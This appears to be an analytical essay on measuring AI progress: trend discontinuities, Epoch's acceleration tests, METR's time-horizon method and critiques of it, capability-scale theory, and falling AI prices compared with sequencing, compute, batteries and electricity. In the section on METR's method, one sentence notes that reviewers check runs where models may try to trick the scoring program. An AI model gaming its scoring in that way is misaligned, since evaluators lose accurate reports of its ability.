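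AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to jump. It started from suggested examples and then searched for data, and it acknowledged in its 2019 account of the method that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases. Its figure of 12 trends in 38, or 32%, is therefore something like an upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post's guess is that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in 50, and that even this may be too high.

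The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. If they followed a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warships of the period better, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

The frequency of jumps also depends on the metric. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends for a single product feature, such as height or size, but in only two of six trends for how well a product did its main job. None of the jumps in those two was large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aircraft became faster year by year, but they could not hold the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, it was about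 four times as fast as the best liners.

Measuring jumps in years of progress can hide large jumps in fast technologies. In an exponential trend with growth rate r, a jump by a factor J equals (ln J)/r years, so a doubling equals 35 years for US milk and 17 months for transistors. METR's time horizon, for which r is 1.22 a year, would have to rise about 200,000-fold at once to count as even a moderate jump. Sequencing cost fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008, but that would not have qualified, because it was only about seven years of progress at the earlier rate.

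AI Impacts' results for AI itself are hard to interpret for this reason. The group found no jump of more than ten years in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition and set off the modern boom in deep learning. But AI progresses so quickly that the absence of a ten-year jump rules out very little.

### Has AI sped up?

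Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the question so far. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one allowed a break at the date that gave the best BIC, one had separate lines for reasoning and other models, and the remaining five bent upward. Epoch then ran hindcasts with each curve and measured the errors over the six months after each cut-off date. It had chosen the six-month span in advance, and it checked whether dropping some of the data changed the ranking of the curves.

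Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The fit had a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so the data do not establish a sharp break or a precise new rate.

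A single line fit the WeirdML results best. Epoch points out that the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Progress was still fast, with the horizon estimates in the worked example doubling about every five months throughout.

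Splitting the models by type avoids searching for the best date, and there is an engineering reason to expect a difference. But three results out of four are weaker evidence than three independent experiments, because many of the same models appear in every measure. Those three results also come mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

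METR's latest figures are consistent with a faster pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. This is a log rate of 2.31 a year, or tenfold annual growth, compared with 1.29 for METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure for March 2025 was about an hour. If the two figures are comparable, the doubling time averaged 4.2 months over the 20 months to November 2026. Forecasters were already estimating tenfold annual growth in early 2026, so the November result suggests that the faster pace has continued rather than increased again.

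Errors in the human working times probably did not create this speed-up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth.

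The choice of long tasks is a bigger concern. In the version METR released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. A separate problem is that equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Record horizons in 2023 and 2024 passed through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found little change in difficulty. The small change in difficulty would make the earlier trend look too fast and hide part of a later speed-up.

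### One company's acceleration

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

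The estimated speed-up depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. Mowshowitz considers that reading untenable once unreleased models are included, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

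The baseline could make the change look larger than it was. Infobae reports METR's own warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending. Imas and Garicano do not settle how much AI itself contributed, so their view differs from METR's 80% mainly in emphasis.

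### The AI speed-up beside the controls

The table compares rates before and after a break. Its figures for books come from AI Impacts, which found that production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

| Series | Earlier log rate | Later log rate | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, before and after 1940 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 19 |
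| Genome sequencing, before and after October 2007 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Book production, before and after the printing press | 0.007 | 0.016 | 2.4 |
| METR's time horizon, long-run and November 2026 | 1.29 | 2.31 | 1.8 |
| Memory chip capacity, before and after 1998 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Genome sequencing, before and after October 2011 | 1.71 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Processor clock speed, before and after 2004 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

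The ratios in the last column are a fairer comparison than the rates themselves. Raising a measure to a power, such as squaring it, multiplies all its log rates by that power but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. By this standard the AI speed-up is ordinary. A factor of 1.8, or even the two to three that Epoch found, is below the factor for sequencing. AI is unusual because it sped up from a rate that was already high, but how high that rate is depends on using task length as the measure.

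The speed-ups in the table are famous ones, so they are a demanding standard for comparison. Farmer and Lafond's volatility formula gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary technology's pace varies. For a fast technology on their line, the yearly volatility is about 0.76 times the rate r. The difference between one year's growth and the average of the previous two then has a standard error of 0.76r × √(1 + 1/2), or 0.93r. A doubling of the pace is therefore only about 1.1 standard errors, and would happen about one time in seven even if the underlying rate had not changed.

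AI progress has been steadier than that formula predicts. Fitting the same random walk to the ten WeirdML horizons gives a volatility of about 0.7, roughly half the predicted value. Part of this steadiness is artificial, because a series of records cannot fall. At that volatility, a one-year doubling of pace would be a change of about two standard errors, which would pass the usual threshold for a date fixed in advance but not Andrews's threshold for a date found by searching.

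Epoch's evidence from several measures makes a real speed-up in programming and mathematics more likely than not, but nobody has run Epoch's procedure on a large database of technology costs to see how often it detects a speed-up. The speed-ups in the control technologies lasted for very different lengths of time. Computing's faster era lasted at least six decades, while sequencing improved faster for four years and then more slowly than it had before 2008.

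## Capability scores and task length as outcome measures

Anyone who says that AI progress has doubled in speed assumes that equal intervals on some scale represent equal amounts of progress. Costs in constant dollars meet that condition, at least as a measure of cost. Test scores and capability indices may not, and if they don't, the shape of a trend depends partly on how the scale's designers spaced its values.

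### Three kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, used for length, money and working time, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

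Percentages, and therefore exponential trends, depend on where zero is. Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is a 100% increase in Celsius, a 36% increase in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68 degrees), and a 3.5% increase in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its values, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, and relabelling can turn a straight line into almost any rising curve.

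Chess ratings show how much a trend can depend on the choice of scale. In Arpad Elo's system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent whose strength never changes.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
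| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially with a doubling time of 14 months, and the expected score flattens out. Each column is an exact conversion of the others, so no further data about the games could show which shape is right.

Calling a trend exponential is still informative if its unit has a meaning of its own. Odds have one, since a bookmaker pays out on them, and this program's odds double every 14 months. But no one can say whether its chess ability grows exponentially until someone defines a unit of chess ability.

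### Benchmarks, ratings and the Epoch index

Twice the benchmark score means twice as many correct answers, but it doesn't imply twice the ability. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 20. If the test's makers add 100 easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 70% and 60%, so the first model's score is only one sixth higher than the second's instead of twice as high. Near the ceiling, the apparent size of even a single model's improvement depends on the measure used. A rise from 98% to 99% adds one percentage point, but it halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

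Elo ratings have no ceiling, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning anywhere on the scale. Some websites rate language models this way by asking users which of two answers they prefer. But the ratings measure only success against other competitors. A small, reliable advantage can produce ten-to-one odds, and most of the work people want from AI doesn't involve beating an opponent.

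To combine many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness, meaning how sharply scores respond to capability. The zero and the unit of C are conventions, so a model with twice the ECI of another is not twice as capable.

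The differences between ECI scores, which are meant to be meaningful, depend on the logistic curve in the formula. With α equal to 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Under the Cauchy curve, another S-shaped curve that METR (2026) tried on its own data in March, the second step would count as 1.9 times the first. Switching to that curve would change the distances between models but hardly change their ranking.

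*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends on those distances. The threshold is crossed when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and Cotra reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed it. A claim of "twice as fast" stays true if the scale's zero or unit changes, but it can become false if the scale is stretched unevenly. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The index is rising twice as fast in the second year, but if each point below 110 represents twice as much ability as each point above it, ability grew by the same amount in both years.

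### The argument that capability has no good axis

Some critics conclude that AI capability has no good scale to plot on a vertical axis. A score has to track the ability that the test measures, and that ability has to track the one people care about, such as skill at research. Loose relationships can be enough to rank models, because a model that answers more maths questions is probably better at maths, but saying how much better requires both relationships to be almost exact. For example, typing speed is a good ratio scale, but doubling a novelist's typing speed does not double their skill at writing novels.

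A recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has the same problem. He suggested that developers compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Log-perplexity has an exact meaning in information theory, but according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. It then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

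The critics also argue that the ECI and METR's time horizon are nearly one picture on two scales. For a model with horizon h, METR's formula for the chance of completing a task that takes people a time t is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the ECI formula with ln h in place of capability, ln t in place of difficulty and β as the steepness. If the two sets of tests put the models in the same order with the same relative spacing, a straight-line trend on the index becomes exponential when converted to minutes.

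Nguyen and Fithian found something close to this in METR's data. They estimated an ability score for each AI model, treating each task's difficulty as unknown. When they rescaled the scores and used them as exponents, the results matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996.

The range of METR's task lengths also helps explain the match. Tasks in the January 2026 suite run from one second to just under 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If their lengths were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks a model completes. A series of models that gained 10 points every year would then have a horizon that grew exponentially.

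On this view, the trend is exponential because of how human completion time grows with task difficulty. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need by a constant factor, an AI that climbs one step a year will show exponential growth in hours. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also has a strange implication. METR's estimates are 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so that single version step would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

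The same model can look quite different on the two measures. In May 2026, some commentators thought Claude Mythos had "broken" METR's task-length chart. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the model's ECI score was not far off trend.

If the two measures are closely related, their agreement is weaker evidence for the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to the reasoning models of 2024. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as those models, and METR's suite switches from single-step tasks to longer ones at a task length of about a minute. If the newer and longer tests respond more sharply to a given gain in ability, steady progress could look like acceleration on both charts. The fitted steepness in the ECI should correct for this if the logistic curve has the right shape for every benchmark. The speed-up could therefore be partly an artefact, but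 this reasoning isn't enough to establish that it is, or how large the artefact would be.

### Why human time is a better unit

The best reply is that hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. The scale has a true zero and doesn't depend on which curve an analyst fits, and two hours of a programmer's time cost twice as much as one. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to an external scale as the key idea of METR's chart. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes the hope for an "omnibenchmark" that would measure almost any model on almost any task in the same unit.

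The claim that the time horizon, the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, doubles every seven months is a factual claim, whatever intelligence turns out to be. It does not show that intelligence or usefulness doubles on the same schedule. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

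### How METR computes a horizon

Before METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, its suite had 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks and five research-engineering problems. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work.

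METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The professionals have little or no prior knowledge of the tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

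Each AI model attempts every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for attempts to trick the scoring program. METR then chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n variants a weight of 1/√n.

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's original suite, doubling a task's length multiplied a model's odds of failure by about 1.8 on average (β = 0.87), which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon a two-hundredth. The 99% figure is pure extrapolation. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

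The 50% chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

Better results can also shorten a model's fitted horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, so it drops to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

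### What a reanalysis changed

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started from a version of METR's formula with one β for all AI models, which METR had already found to predict better than a separate β for each.

They built two alternatives. One replaces ln t with a flexible rising curve, the same for every AI model. The other also gives each task a difficulty of its own:

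difficulty = f(log t) + effect of the task's family + effect of the task itself

Here f is again a flexible rising curve. This second alternative also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the formulas to the rest and predicted the results on the missing families. Both alternatives predicted better than the starting formula on all twelve measures they used. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

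The exponential growth still holds. The horizons are fitted without release dates, so the formula does not build in the growth. The time a task takes humans also predicts its difficulty for AI well across the whole suite, and the fitted curves for the strongest models nearly coincide.

Equal distances on the chart's logarithmic axis can represent different gains in ability. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Beyond 30 hours, where forecasters extend the line, there could also be ranges where difficulty barely changes with task length and others where it rises steeply.

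### The human times and the task sample

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote for METR about the measure's limitations. Judgement calls about how long the tasks take humans could shift the results by more than a factor of 1.25. For instance, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average task length by about 25%.

Kwa was also concerned that METR's choice of tasks could introduce a selection bias, because its staff mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. Any task that a program can score can also serve as training material, so models may do better on such tasks than on ordinary work. Very long horizons have no definite meaning, because most projects lasting months involve other people and the suite had no such tasks.

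Kwa still stands by the slope of the long-run trend and by the forecast based on it, that the horizon will reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

METR found in March that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

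Witkin (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that the chart cannot be saved. The engineers who timed the longer tasks came mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff, and each task had only about three successful timed attempts. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but Witkin thinks the average participant could still earn more by working slowly. In a separate test on problems from METR's own code, the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired engineers. On the half of the tasks that most resembled messy real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

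An error of the same proportion at every task length would not change the slope, but Witkin argues that the error may grow with task length, because experts may save little time on very short tasks and a great deal on long ones. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons grew about 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If the time for the longest tasks was five times too long and the time for the shortest was right, correcting the error would remove 2.3 doublings and lengthen the average doubling time by a quarter. Correcting an 18-fold error would lengthen it by a little over half. Growth would still be fast, but a trend measured over only two or three years could change much more.

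Witkin is also concerned that models might have seen published solutions in training. Of the 35 families of longer tasks that Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions. METR later recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, and most changed by 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7, mostly because it had done so well on the five research-engineering problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

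Witkin is right that the hours are imprecise and describe an unusual group of workers, but this matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed.

### Chess as a control

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) reports a control comparison with chess programs by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If METR had chosen chess as its set of tasks, a similar analysis would have given computers time horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s, and would give modern chess programs horizons of decades. Besiroglu called the predictions for the 1990s absurd.

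The calculation needs a conversion from chess ratings to human time, because nobody has watched a person think about a game for ten years. Suppose that each doubling of thinking time adds s rating points to a player's strength. A program that is D points stronger than an expert who takes two hours over a game then has a horizon of

2 hours × 2^(D/s)

If the program's rating rises by the same number of points every year, its horizon grows exponentially. With D at 1,100 points and s at 100, the horizon is about 4,100 hours, or two working years. It rises to 14 working years if s is 80, and to 330 if s is 60. The value of s is uncertain, so modest changes in it can move the estimate from years to centuries. Ho calls the relationship speculative, but thinks the broader point holds.

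Chess programs became as good as people who had hours to think, and then far better, but they still could not do any other hour-long job. An exponential rise in task length is therefore not unique to today's AI, and a long horizon in one domain does not by itself predict anything about another. This is easier to see in hindsight, because some researchers once considered chess highly relevant to building a general intelligence, as many now consider programming to be.

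The comparison with chess is limited because engineers built chess programs for a single game, whereas METR tests general-purpose models that also write essays and answer medical questions. METR also timed people on most of its tasks instead of converting from a rating. The chess results don't show whether the trend holds in other kinds of work.

### Evidence from other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine existing benchmarks and found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions. These horizons were all doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer through a browser or desktop, but they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. Growth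 was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

For several benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed the average β from its own suite and calculated a horizon from the score. Those horizons are scores converted to minutes, so critics of the vertical axis would expect them to look exponential. The benchmarks are also a selective sample, because researchers tend to write tests for abilities they expect to improve soon.

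In some domains, scores can't be usefully converted to task lengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which mainly reflects that long videos are not much harder than short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which the time humans needed for a task was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

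These results partly answer the chess objection, because the same general models improved quickly in several intellectual domains, which no chess program did. But a time horizon measured in one domain does not hold in others, and the rate of growth does not hold for physical work. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

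Real research work falls in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. Both horizons are rough estimates, and the March figure is well below the range of the data. The October horizon was about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured on tasks with checkable answers.

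The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

Tasks that need judgement are harder still to place on the chart. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers rate the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

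## The price of a fixed level of performance

Prices avoid several of the problems of capability scores. They have a true zero, they exist for almost every technology, and economists can correct them all for general inflation in the same way. Analysts then only have to rank performance. For example, to find the lowest price of a 75% score on an exam, they need to know which models reach 75%, but not how much more capable one model is than another.

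### The price of light

The classic example is a history of lighting by the economist William Nordhaus, who also measured the progress of computing. Ordinary price indexes track the prices of candles, gas and electricity, but people buy these partly for the light they give. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus 1994) tracks the price of the light itself. Nordhaus chose lighting because illumination is the same service in every period, while many of the things people buy today did not exist in 1800.

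A bright household bulb gives roughly 1,000 lumen-hours of light in an hour. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) shows how much work that amount of light took from 100,000 BCE to 1992. Measuring in working time allows comparisons between periods that had different currencies or none.

Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Over 192 years, that is an error of only 3.6% to 3.9% a year. An error of that size would hardly matter for AI prices, but it is as large as the rate of improvement of some slower technologies.

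The method is less reliable when the service itself changes. Electric light has no smoke or open flame, and a count of lumens misses those benefits. AI services change much faster than lighting did, and a cheap model that matches an older one on an exam may be better or worse at other tasks. Prices can also differ from costs, because a company may charge a premium while it has no rivals or sell at a loss.

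### Epoch's price of thought

In a study for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman apply the same idea to AI and call the result the price of thought. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks from 2023 onward. This price fell by about 47% a quarter on average, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴). That is roughly a 13-fold fall, or a log rate of 2.56. The price fell more slowly for the two sets of game puzzles, at 39% to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster for mathematics, at 50% to 52% (16- to 19-fold).

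Roodman and Bye illustrate the fall in price with a score of 75% on the science exam GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

The price decline is steep partly because models had only recently reached that score. When a model first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye describe the later pace as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages. In log rates, which Epoch uses to compare AI with other technologies, the pace drops from 4.3 to 1.5 a year, so it is a little over a third as fast.

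According to Pplware, prices fell fastest at the start on three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest this is because the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they did not test this explanation.

The average price decline can stay at 13-fold a year even as the decline slows at each performance level, provided that models keep reaching new levels. If developers stopped improving the best models, the existing levels would age and the average would move towards the slower rate. A forecast that AI prices will keep falling 13-fold a year is therefore partly a forecast that capabilities will keep improving.

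There is less evidence from before 2023. Roodman and Bye say that coarser data show the same pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. A figure from Stanford's AI Index, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, supports this. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. However, this is a price per token, so it doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs for an answer.

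### The four comparators

Emberson and Roodman compare AI prices with four other price series. The table gives their dates and yearly factors, as Pplware reports them, and the log rates and halving times that follow from those factors.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Annual log rate | Halving time | AI's log rate ÷ this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.56 | 3 months | 1 |
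| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 0.61 | 14 months | 4 |
| Compute | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 0.41 | 20 months | 6 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 0.15 | 5 years | 18 |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 0.05 | 14 years | 54 |

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing. They mean the ratio of the log rates, 2.56/0.61, so the price of AI takes about a quarter as long to fall by any given factor.

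Other ways of comparing the same two trends give very different numbers. In one year the AI price falls by 92% and the sequencing price by 46%, so the AI drop is twice as large. Expressed as factors, the yearly declines are 13 and 1.84, which differ by a factor of seven. Over two years the factors are 169 and 3.4, which differ by a factor of 50. The ratio of log rates is the best choice because it doesn't depend on the period the analyst picks.

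These figures show how fast prices fell, not how long the decline lasted. The price of compute fell about 80-billion-fold over 61 years. At 13-fold a year, the AI price would fall about 2,200-fold in three years, and it would need almost ten years at that pace to match the total decline in the price of compute.

### Auditing the comparison

Four comparators are too few to show by rank alone that AI's rate is unusual, since an ordinary technology would rank first of the five one time in five. Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series provide a larger test, and AI's rate is three times the highest rate among them. But most of those series track the cost of a unit of product, such as a tonne of a chemical, without adjusting for quality. AI's high rank is also weaker evidence because anyone choosing it for the comparison today already knows that its price has fallen quickly.

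The periods differ too. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the compute series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, while Epoch measured AI only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. The end dates of the two older series probably do little to make AI's price decline look faster by comparison. The cost of building coal-fired power stations in the United States stopped falling around 1970 and then rose, so a longer electricity series might well show a slower decline. The price of the hardware that runs AI fell 30% a year for the same performance, according to a 2024 estimate. This is a log rate of 0.36, close to the 0.41 for compute up to 2001.

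The length of the series matters more. An average over several decades mixes fast and slow periods, while a three-year series can fall entirely within a fast one. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell at a log rate of 1.71 from October 2007 to October 2011, its fastest four years. Compared with that rate, AI's lead shrinks from four times to one and a half times. In its fastest single year, the cost of sequencing fell 21-fold, more than AI's average annual drop. Still, the AI price fell faster than the cost of sequencing did in any four-year period, so the choice of period accounts for much of the lead but not all.

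The comparison also favors AI because models reached every score in the study recently, and the price of achieving a score falls fastest when the score is new. Lithium-ion batteries had been on sale for more than three decades by the end of their price series. The rate for AI scores that are already two years old (1.54) is a somewhat fairer match, though two years is still early for a technology.

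Falling compute prices account for part of the fall in AI prices, so AI and compute are not independent cases. If hardware contributes 0.36 a year, everything else contributes about 2.20, still five times the rate for compute. Sequencing has also benefited from cheaper computers, so subtracting hardware gains from AI alone slightly biases the comparison against AI.

| Comparison with DNA sequencing | AI's log rate | Sequencing's log rate | Ratio |
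|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.56 | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| AI without hardware gains | 2.20 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| AI performance levels two years old | 1.54 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| Sequencing's fastest four years | 2.56 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.54 | 1.71 | 0.9 |

The last row compares a slow phase of AI price declines with the fastest phase for sequencing, so it is harsher on AI than a fair test would be. It still shows that AI does not rank first under every reasonable choice of period and age.

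Finally, the products differ in kind. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this. Their AI price covers a varied and changing set of services, while the other series are market prices of more uniform goods. The electricity series gives the price of a kilowatt-hour, whereas Nordhaus would have priced the light it produces. If better lamps and appliances added as much to the annual rate of decline as Nordhaus's correction did for lighting, the price of the services electricity provides would have fallen at about 0.085 a year. The AI price would then have fallen about 30 times as fast as electricity's, instead of 54 times.

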